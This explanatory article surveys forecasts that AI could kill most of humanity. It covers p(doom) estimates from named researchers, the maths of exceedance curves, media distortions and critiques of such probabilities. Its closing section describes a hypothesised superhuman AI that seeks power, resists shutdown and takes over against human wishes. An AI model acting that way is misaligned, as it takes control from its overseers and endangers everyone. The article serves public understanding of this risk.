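# Forecasts that AI could kill most of humanity: the numbers, the reasoning and the evidence

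## What it means to forecast that three quarters of humanity will die

Forecasts of mass death from artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of how likely AI systems, or people using them, are to kill a large part of humanity or all of it. Some of the people who build or study AI have made such forecasts, usually as percentages. Much of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The worry is that a superintelligence could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and could gain decisive control over the world against human wishes, which is called an AI takeover. Other warnings concern people who use AI to build weapons, especially biological ones.

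In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as a sign of consensus in the field. The subject drew far wider attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving the AI company Anthropic because its work was too dangerous. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN that the warning "really is about literally everyone on the planet dying".

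Forecasts differ in how severe an outcome they describe, so comparing only their percentages often means comparing different events. The death of three quarters of humanity is a useful reference point for sorting them. It would far exceed any death toll in recorded history but still leave many people alive.

### Three readings of "75 per cent"

A headline that puts AI, death and "75 per cent" together could mean that there is a 75 per cent chance that everyone dies. It could also mean that 75 per cent of people will die, in which case the figure gives the size of the disaster but not its probability. Or 75 per cent of humanity could be the expected loss, an average that a forecaster calculates by multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding up the results.

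A death toll of 75 per cent of the world's population of about 8.3 billion would be 6.2 billion people, leaving 2.1 billion alive. If a forecaster instead gives a 75 per cent chance that everyone dies, and rules out partial losses, the possible outcomes are 8.3 billion deaths or none. An expected loss of 75 per cent also comes to 6.2 billion deaths, but it is an average that quite different beliefs can produce. Even odds between the death of everyone and the death of half of humanity give that average, and so does a three-in-four chance of extinction with no deaths otherwise. The expected loss alone is therefore consistent with any probability of extinction from zero to 75 per cent.

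All three claims can give the same figure of 6.2 billion deaths, which is probably why people confuse them so easily, but they differ on whether anyone survives.

### Catastrophe and extinction

An event's mortality share is the fraction of people alive at the time who die in it. Extinction is a share of 100 per cent, although some studies also count a fall below a few thousand survivors. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but not all of it, and forecasting studies often set the threshold at 10 per cent. A share of 75 per cent is therefore an extreme global catastrophe. It would leave 2.1 billion survivors, about the world's population around 1930.

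The last quarter of humanity would be harder to kill than its size suggests. Whatever kills people in crowded cities, or cuts them off from food and power, may never reach remote islands and self-sufficient farms. Famine after a large nuclear war could kill billions and still spare whole countries. A scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote in Scientific American that his team began its study of AI and extinction from the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out. The team meant to challenge that hypothesis, which has an obvious weakness because a hostile AI system, unlike a famine, might look for survivors.

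Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, even one without mass death. The disaster would count as existential if the 2.1 billion survivors never recovered, or lived on under AI systems they could not remove, but not if they rebuilt their societies over some centuries.

### The period and the baseline

Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a hundred years without any contribution from AI, so a forecast that three quarters of humanity will die is meaningless unless it states a period and a cause. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes a well-made question that states both, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in which specialists and experienced forecasters estimated long-run dangers. Participants were asked for the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen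 causes the death, within a five-year period, of more than 1 per cent of "humans alive at the beginning of the period". Because the percentage is based on the people alive at the start, births and slow changes in population don't affect the count.

The choice of period affects which events count as catastrophes. The same tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20 per cent of the world's people. Both took decades, so it is unclear whether any event in recorded history would qualify.

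### The exceedance curve

The mortality share, D, is the fraction of humanity that dies, from 0 to 1. The exceedance probability P(D ≥ x) is the probability that at least a share x of humanity dies. Its curve starts at 1 when x = 0, because a toll of zero or more is certain. The curve never rises as x grows, because any event that kills 75 per cent of people has also killed 50 per cent. Extinction is at the far right, where x = 1.

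The area under the curve equals the expected mortality share:

E[D] = ∫₀¹ P(D ≥ x) dx

We can see why by dividing humanity into a hundred equal groups and supposing that the disaster kills them in order. The fortieth group dies only if the toll reaches 40 per cent, so it adds one hundredth of humanity multiplied by P(D ≥ 0.40) to the expected loss. That product is the area of a thin strip under the curve at 40 per cent. The hundred strips together make up roughly the whole area under the curve, and using smaller groups brings the sum closer to it.

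Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, and a colleague gives a 13.3 per cent chance that exactly 75 per cent of people die. Both otherwise expect no deaths. Her curve is flat at a height of 0.10 from x = 0 to x = 1, so the area under it is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. His curve is flat at 0.133 until x = 0.75 and then drops to zero, so its area is 0.133 × 0.75, or about 0.10. Both forecasts therefore give the same expected death toll of 10 per cent of humanity, or 830 million people. He thinks a disaster is more likely than she does, but he sees no chance of extinction, because 2.1 billion people survive even in his worst case. Someone who cares only about people now alive may find the two forecasts equally bad, while someone who also cares about future generations will find hers much worse.

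Published forecasts seldom give more than one or two points on the curve, but two points limit the values between them. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports figures from a study that involved 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. They gave a 2.1 per cent chance that an AI-caused catastrophe kills at least 10 per cent of people by the end of the century, and a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction. Because the chance of losing at least a given share of people cannot rise as that share grows, a forecaster who holds both views must put the chance of losing at least 75 per cent between 0.38 and 2.1 per cent.

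Where it falls in that range depends on how often a disaster keeps going once it has begun. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus have estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will cut the human population by 95 per cent or more. The question comes from a series by Tamay (2018), which counts a fall of at least 10 per cent within five years as a catastrophe. Users put the chance at 30 per cent, which implies at least a 30 per cent chance that such a catastrophe also passes the 75 per cent mark. This estimate is not firm, since at another point, when 241 people had made forecasts, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) showed 45 per cent for the same question, with a spread from 13 to 86 per cent.

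The curve also resolves some apparent contradictions. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Metaculus forecasts conflict with one another. One question gave a 0.3 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, while the Ragnarök series implied a 3.66 or 12.16 per cent chance, depending on the method of aggregation, that the population would fall by more than 95 per cent. These forecasts can be consistent, because a 95 per cent fall would still leave about 415 million people. The 3.66 per cent figure fits the extinction forecast if roughly one such collapse in twelve goes on to kill everyone. The users may not have reasoned this way, since different people may have answered each question.

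### The thresholds in use

The word "catastrophic" can describe outcomes that differ in scale by several orders of magnitude. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over several anonymous rounds. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The study defines catastrophic as, for example, more than one million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, so an outcome can qualify without killing anyone. The death of three quarters of humanity would be about 6,200 times the study's threshold for deaths.

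The table converts the common thresholds into people, on a population of 8.3 billion.

| Threshold | Deaths | Survivors | An example of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million deaths (0.012%) | 1 million | 8.3 billion | "Catastrophic" harm in Saeri and colleagues |
| 10% | 830 million | 7.5 billion | "Catastrophe" in the tournament, as *The Extinction Tournament* describes it |
| Half, or "most" | 4.15 billion or more | 4.15 billion or fewer | Nine forecasters' estimate for 2200, in The Irish Times |
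| 75% | 6.2 billion | 2.1 billion | A reference point; no named forecast |
| Near-extinction (95%) | 7.9 billion | 415 million | The conditional question on Metaculus |
| Extinction | 8.3 billion | None, or under 5,000 in the tournament | Soares's warning, in Scripps News |

### Where the 75 per cent comes from

No named AI researcher, executive or forecaster appears to have predicted that AI will kill 75 per cent of humanity. That share is a reference point, and the figures that most resemble it refer to other things. P(doom) is the usual shorthand for a person's own probability that AI causes a catastrophe, so a p(doom) of 70 or 80 per cent doesn't specify how many people would die. A forecast about "half of humanity" uses a lower threshold, so the forecaster must consider that outcome at least as likely as the loss of three quarters.

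In September 2026, stories such as TMZ's *Bill Gates Says A.I. Could Kill At Least A Billion People* (2026) spread the figure of a billion deaths, about 12 per cent of the world's population. Business Today's *Bill Gates warns AI could trigger events causing ‘billion deaths’* points out that Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was describing the possible scale of harm if malicious people use advanced AI, not predicting that it will happen. He gave a number of deaths without a probability, the reverse of a p(doom).

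The nearest thing to such a forecast is more pessimistic and rather vague. Imagining the Digital Future's *Advances in artificial intelligence will add greater velocity* quotes an unnamed contributor to a collection of views on life in 2040, who wrote in November 2023 that "Earth’s population will shrink to one-tenth of today’s number". The contributor expected war, pandemics and global warming to kill billions over the next few decades, with AI speeding up all three. The text doesn't say how many of those deaths AI would cause or when the population would fall to one-tenth.

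NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* reports an even larger fall in population forecast by Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University. He attributes the fall to a collapse in births after AI takes over people's jobs. Such a decline could almost empty the planet while the share of people killed stayed at zero, because nobody would need to die early.

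### Why "doom" has no fixed place on the scale

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* says that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Well-known estimates are similarly ambiguous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A survey of researchers at leading AI conferences asked about outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", where extinction is only an example. Neither phrase specifies a value of x, so neither estimate gives a point on the exceedance curve.

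Disempowerment is even harder to place. It means that humans permanently lose control over their future, which could happen with any share of them dying, from none to all. Saeri and colleagues faced this difficulty when they built their severity scale. They put "authoritarian lock-in", a political order that nobody can undo, on the same level as one million deaths, but concede in a footnote that it might belong nearer to 100 million. There is no rate for converting lost freedom into lost lives, so a forecaster who adds the two together under "doom" is making an unstated assumption about how they compare.

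### What the probability itself expresses

Even a forecast with a clear threshold, period and cause expresses one person's degree of belief. The usual check on such beliefs is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance should happen. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because there are no past cases to count and nobody would be left to record the result. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just making a wild guess", according to Axios. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in a Scripps News story that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that the predictions of doom give too little detail for that.

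In a passage quoted by The Irish Times, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", although she suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. The newspaper compares their figures with those of nine expert forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. The dates explain part of the gap, since the superforecasters' estimates run only to 2100. But the different thresholds make the disagreement larger, because the nine gave a far higher probability to the death of most of humanity than the superforecasters gave to the death of 10 per cent.

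## The numbers AI researchers and executives have stated

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought these forecasts to wide attention, gave no number with his warning. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post on X, quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people developing the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

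Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he said, adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In a follow-up he said that current models pose a "low" risk and that he worries about the superintelligence that could emerge once AI systems improve themselves, so his forecast is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

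Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that people find hard to check, also backed Coxon. He wrote that developers believe AI "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years, and that senior employees tend to be the most concerned. He gave no probability, and "similarly bad outcomes" could include ones in which people survive.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Inside a laboratory, the article says, a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but outsiders hear it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety just before takeoff. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for his colleagues. President Trump has said that predictions of AI killing people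 "won't happen", according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* took a weary tone, listing AI after nuclear weapons and rising seas.

Other AI researchers had already expressed views like Hubinger's. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning. The sentence gives no probability, period or death toll, so people with very different forecasts could agree to it. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 per cent that year, while Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, put his p(doom)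 above 80 per cent.

### Individual estimates

Many of the best-known estimates appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies the book Nate Soares co-wrote to argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The dates on the quotations are useful, but the people who chose the quotations are arguing for that view. The table combines these quotations with estimates from news reports. A dash means the quotation or report doesn't give that detail.

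| Speaker | Date | Number | Outcome | Period | Condition | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Badly done AI", in the interviewer's words | 100% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | – | – | Unclear |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 | – | An average (see below) |
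| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 2023 | 70% | "AI doom" | – | – | Unclear |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2023 | Over 80% | "p(doom)" | – | – | Unclear |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | Over 50% | The "existential threat" | – | – | Unclear |
| Geoffrey Hinton, in Axios | – | 10–20% | Human extinction | – | – | 100% |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 2024 | 50% | AI systems "wiping us all out" | "Undefined" | The current approach to AI | 100% |
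| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | – | – | Unclear |
| Elon Musk, in Axios | – | Up to 20% | "The risk" | – | – | Unclear |
| Four unnamed AI developers, relayed by Paul Tudor Jones | May 2025 | 10% | AI will "destroy 50% of humanity" | 20 years | – | 50% |
| Nate Soares | September 2026 | "The most likely outcome" | "Literally everyone on the planet dying" | – | – | 100% |
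| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills "all humans" | Ten years | – | 100% |
| Bill Gates | September 2026 | None | "A billion deaths" | – | People "with ill intent" use AI | 12% |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity, or derails civilisation | Ten years | "It depends on what we do next" | Unclear |
| Nikola Jurkovic, METR | November 2026 | About 50% | Humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" | By the end of 2030 | No substantial slowdown | Unclear |

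Hinton appears twice because his higher figure is 2.5 to 5 times his lower one. The higher figure is his personal estimate, and the lower one may give more weight to colleagues who disagree with him. Soares gives no percentage but calls extinction "the most likely outcome". This means he thinks it more likely than any single alternative, though with several alternatives its probability could still be below 50 per cent. His reasons, and those behind the other very high estimates, come from the theoretical argument about superhuman AI.

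Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, regards catastrophe as close to certain, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses the danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in ten. An existential catastrophe need not involve mass death, so his figure doesn't imply a particular death toll.

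### What the estimates imply about a 75 per cent loss

None of the speakers in the table gives a probability that at least three quarters of humanity will die, but many of their estimates limit what it could be. Extinction would include a loss of that size, for example, so the chance of such a loss must be at least as high as the chance of extinction. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies a chance above 10 per cent within a decade, and Mostaque's implies 50 per cent or more over a period he doesn't define.

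The vaguer estimates, by contrast, set only a maximum for the chance of mass death. Amodei surely counts the death of 6.2 billion people as things going "really, really badly", so his estimate for that outcome can be no higher than 25 per cent. It could be much lower, because the phrase may also cover disasters in which few people die. Jurkovic's coin toss likewise includes futures in which humans lose power but stay alive. His estimate for extinction could be higher or lower than Hubinger's 10 per cent, so the two percentages alone don't show that he thinks mass death is more likely than Hubinger does.

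An interviewer asked Krakovna for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100, and she said "off the top of my head" that it was about 20 per cent. If she faces the same danger as the average person, that probability equals the expected mortality share, which is the area under the exceedance curve. The probability of AI killing at least 75 per cent of humanity then cannot exceed 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or about 27 per cent, because that probability multiplied by 0.75 cannot exceed the expected share of 0.20. However, Krakovna may not regard herself as average, and she might expect to die of something else before 2100.

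### The statements that give a death toll

Gates made his remark on the American television programme *Meet the Press* when asked whether AI could end humanity, according to Prokerala's *AI could cause billion deaths* (2026). His answer was closer to a no than many reports suggested. Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, wrote that Gates could see a future in which AI wipes out humanity, but also quoted him as saying that "it's pretty hard to get to 100%". Gates therefore seems to think that AI could kill a billion people, about 12 per cent of humanity, but is much less likely to kill everyone. His view of a 75 per cent loss is unknown.

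The claim about half of humanity is the closest of these statements to 75 per cent, but it is weakly sourced. Jones, a hedge-fund manager, told CNBC about a breakout session at a technology conference with four developers of AI models. Someone put to them the proposition that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will "destroy 50% of humanity" within 20 years, and all four argued in favour. Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* (2025) notes that he was vague about their reasoning, mentioning only "biohacking" and "weapons", and that he did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The figure therefore came from whoever wrote the proposition, and the public learned of it from Jones's recollection that four unnamed developers had accepted it.

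Taken literally, the proposition conflicts with Hubinger's forecast. If the chance that at least half of humanity dies by 2045 is 10 per cent, the chance of extinction by then is at most 10 per cent, and Hubinger puts it above 10 per cent by 2036. But the four developers may have meant that the chance was at least 10 per cent, which sets no upper limit and so wouldn't conflict with Hubinger's forecast. Their agreement with a round number in a discussion is also weak evidence of what they believe.

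### How the numbers change in the retelling

News coverage has confused the probability of a disaster with its size. In October 2026 Turner, who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind for more than two years, spoke at a conference in New Delhi. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reported a one-in-three chance that AI kills humanity. The Hindi headline of NDTV's *चैटबॉट नहीं, ये AI हैं इंसानों के लिए खतरा* (2026) says that 33 per cent of the population could be wiped out, which would mean about 2.8 billion deaths and 5.5 billion survivors. The article itself correctly describes a 33 per cent chance. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports a broader outcome from the same talk, "human extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation", and adds that Turner called the figure an intuitive assessment, not the result of a formal model.

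Other retellings omit or change other parts of the forecasts. The headline of Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC* includes the 50 per cent of humanity and the 20 years but leaves out the 10 per cent probability. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cuts his ten years to about four. A promotional text for an interview with Kokotajlo, reposted by seemorerocks in *He Risked Everything To Warn You*, describes his 70 per cent first as the chance of "human extinction" and then as the odds of "catastrophe", although his own phrase in 2023 was "AI doom".

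Conditions disappear just as easily. Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, and he published his forecast on Thanksgiving as a letter to his family. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, quotes its opening condition, "Absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development". The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits it. The difference can be large. Suppose someone shares Jurkovic's 50 per cent for a world without a slowdown, thinks the risk would be 10 per cent with one, and gives a slowdown a 40 per cent chance. The overall risk is then

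0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.34

which is close to Turner's one in three. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every detail and publish 50 and 34 per cent, because one of them assumes that nobody slows down and the other allows for the possibility.

*If Anyone Builds It* objects to p(doom) for a related reason. People may give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. Only the first belief is a reason to give up, but a single percentage doesn't show which one a speaker holds. The page warns that high estimates could become self-fulfilling if the public takes "won't" to mean "can't".

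The answers also depend on how the question is asked. After an interviewer gave his own range as "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent", Jan Leike, now a co-lead of alignment science at Anthropic, said he would probably give the same one. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, and Leike might have given a different one if the interviewer hadn't suggested it. Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training AI models, gave separate figures in 2023 for most humans dying and for humanity irreversibly damaging its future, and the second was more than twice the first. One person's answer to the same question can also change a lot over time. Hendrycks's p(doom) rose from about 20 per cent to more than 80 in two years.

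### Who gets asked

Every researcher quoted on the page had signed the Statement on AI Risk, so the quotes cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. News coverage is biased in a similar but milder way, since a researcher who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand seldom has a reason to announce it. Surveys that contact a whole population of researchers avoid some of this bias, and their typical figures are lower than those prominently reported in the news.

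The staff of the leading companies are also a selected group. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the mission of developing AI while avoiding catastrophe, and attracted employees who shared it. Marks's remark that senior people worry more could mean that they know more or, equally, that worried people joined early and were promoted. He published no figures that would show which explanation is right.

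Fame is a poor guide to whose forecast to trust, whether the person is worried about AI or sceptical. Turner makes this point in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) about a sceptic, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The argument applies equally to Hinton, Musk and Turner himself, because building neural networks, or a company that sells them, does not give anyone practice at forecasting what whole societies will do over ten years.

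### The charge that the warnings are marketing

In September 2026 Anthropic was weeks away from a share listing that could value it at two trillion dollars, and critics linked the listing to the warnings about AI. Saying that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". *Prazne obljube pogube* (2026), in the Slovenian weekly Mladina, called the new warnings recycled clichés and denied that the industry's proposals to slow down were altruistic. David Sacks, an informal adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wants rules smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Both companies say that their calls for regulation are sincere.

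Coxon wrote in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt," and claimed that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. His finances partly support his denial. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he left after four months, two months before he would have owned any shares. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic share price. He still owns OpenAI equity, but he criticised OpenAI in the same post. He also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety, an admission that weakens his case and that a publicist would probably have left out.

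The warnings have also carried a commercial risk. Hall then pleaded with investors "not to invest in this company if that is their value system". Soon afterwards Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, ruled out a listing in 2026 and cited concerns about safety, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026). Analysts had expected the listing to raise at least 60 billion dollars. Globes acknowledges that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway, and Anthropic went ahead with its own preparations. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 94 of its 335 pages to warnings, including one about an existential threat to humanity. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk they can think of, so these pages are weaker evidence of sincerity than they look.

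The marketing explanation also doesn't fit the dates and the people involved very well. Legg gave his estimate in 2011, long before companies were selling chatbots, and Bengio is a university scientist. An advertiser also wouldn't choose to say, as Hubinger did, that the company has no plan for controlling its future product. Commercial motives may well affect which warnings a company repeats and when, but they don't explain why so many people hold the belief. Companies can also have a motive to deny the risks. Turner compares the part of the AI industry that calls the risks fake with tobacco firms that lied about lung cancer. We can't use either accusation to judge whether the probability is 0.01 per cent or 50 per cent, because people's motives don't determine whether their estimates are right.

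### The objection that the probabilities have no basis

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that forecasters are sincere but dispute their numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and argue that none works for extinction from AI.

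One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. AI risk forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from either whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

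A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a reliable model. For asteroids, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur, and physicists can calculate how much energy an impact would need to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on inventions and government decisions, for which no comparable model exists.

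The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster might ask us to trust her judgement because of her record on other questions, as people reasonably do in geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a record is almost no evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second overstates every danger with a true probability below 1 per cent, sometimes enormously. But the two differ on only 1 per cent of questions, and the penalty for each error is tiny. Telling them apart with confidence would take about a trillion questions under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalises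 confident errors more heavily.

Those totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes the test much harder because luck in the events each one receives swamps the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and the total is roughly 100,000 questions under either score, with the other assumptions unchanged. Only about a thousand of those would concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent, and a test could consist of these alone, which would be demanding but not absurd. The more basic problem is that someone who is good at forecasting rare floods and coups may still have no special insight into superintelligence.

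Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect these estimates to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. Officials may then misread the estimates. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist with a p(doom) of 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than a number they would call optimistic, which implies a figure near 0.015 per cent. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, because a state owes its citizens a justification they can examine.

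Heidy Khlaaf demands that the predictions be open to disproof. Some of the forecasts in the table have a deadline, but reaching it safely would prove little. Suppose someone thinks Hubinger's risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent or close to zero. If humanity is still here in 2036, her confidence in the 10 per cent figure should fall only from 50 per cent to 47 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1)). Jurkovic's forecast of 50 per cent is easier to test. If 2030 ends without a slowdown and with humans still in charge, the same calculation lowers confidence in his figure to 33 per cent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1)). Kokotajlo's 70 per cent and Hendrycks's 80 per cent had no deadline in the quotations, so surviving to any particular date would not count against them.

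### The reply that decisions need probabilities

Defenders of giving such probabilities argue that a probability can express a degree of belief, not just a frequency. On this Bayesian view, a person starts with an estimate, even a rough one, and revises it as evidence arrives. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding this. That is too strong, because they object to using these particular probabilities to justify laws and say explicitly that they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events.

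Governments cannot avoid judging the risk, because leaving AI unrestricted is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the danger is small enough compared with the benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restrictions are "likely to increase" existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that anyone who thinks the risk is impossible to estimate should have trouble knowing which policies raise it. Words such as "likely" and "negligible" also express probabilities, but they are harder to check than numbers because readers interpret them differently.

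A number also needs to be only as precise as the decision requires. A doctoral researcher quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus in his newsletter argues that p(doom) matters only for specific decisions, so the analysis should begin with the threshold at which a decision would change. Consider a safety rule that would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that kills 6.2 billion people. If the risk is 10 per cent, the rule saves 62 million lives on average. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, it saves 620,000. A cheap rule is worth having in either case, despite the hundredfold disagreement. But the case for a worldwide halt to AI development might depend on which estimate is right, because a halt could delay new medicines and cost a great deal. The complaint that the numbers are baseless has most force for decisions like this.

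Forecasters can also earn some trust on related questions that resolve sooner. Metaculus users put the probability of a full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine, which had no close precedent in recent European history, at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent by 11 February 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February. The same kind of scoring can show who anticipates new AI capabilities or their economic effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor support such forecasts. A good record on those questions would be evidence about how fast AI will advance, but much weaker evidence about whether an advanced system would kill people, or how many, which is where Hubinger and his critics disagree most.

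## The theoretical argument that superhuman AI would end in catastrophe

Most of the very high estimates rest on an argument that is older than today's chatbots. Its versions differ in detail and in confidence, but they share five steps:

1. People build AI systems that make plans and outperform humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. Training gives these systems aims that nobody chose.
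3. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so the systems try to gain power and to prevent a shutdown.
4. Humans cannot stop them.
5. Humans permanently lose control of their future, which is a catastrophe.

The best-known statement of the argument is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out a more cautious version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and gave a probability for each step. Anyone who rejects a single step can reject the conclusion, so much of the debate is about which step is weakest.

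### The reasoning behind the steps

Companies have good reason to build systems that plan, because a system that can run a whole project is worth more than one that only answers questions. Human ability is also unlikely to be the upper limit for AI. Carlsmith points out that a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run at two billion cycles a second. People can also copy a program or run it on a warehouse full of hardware, which they can't do with a brain.

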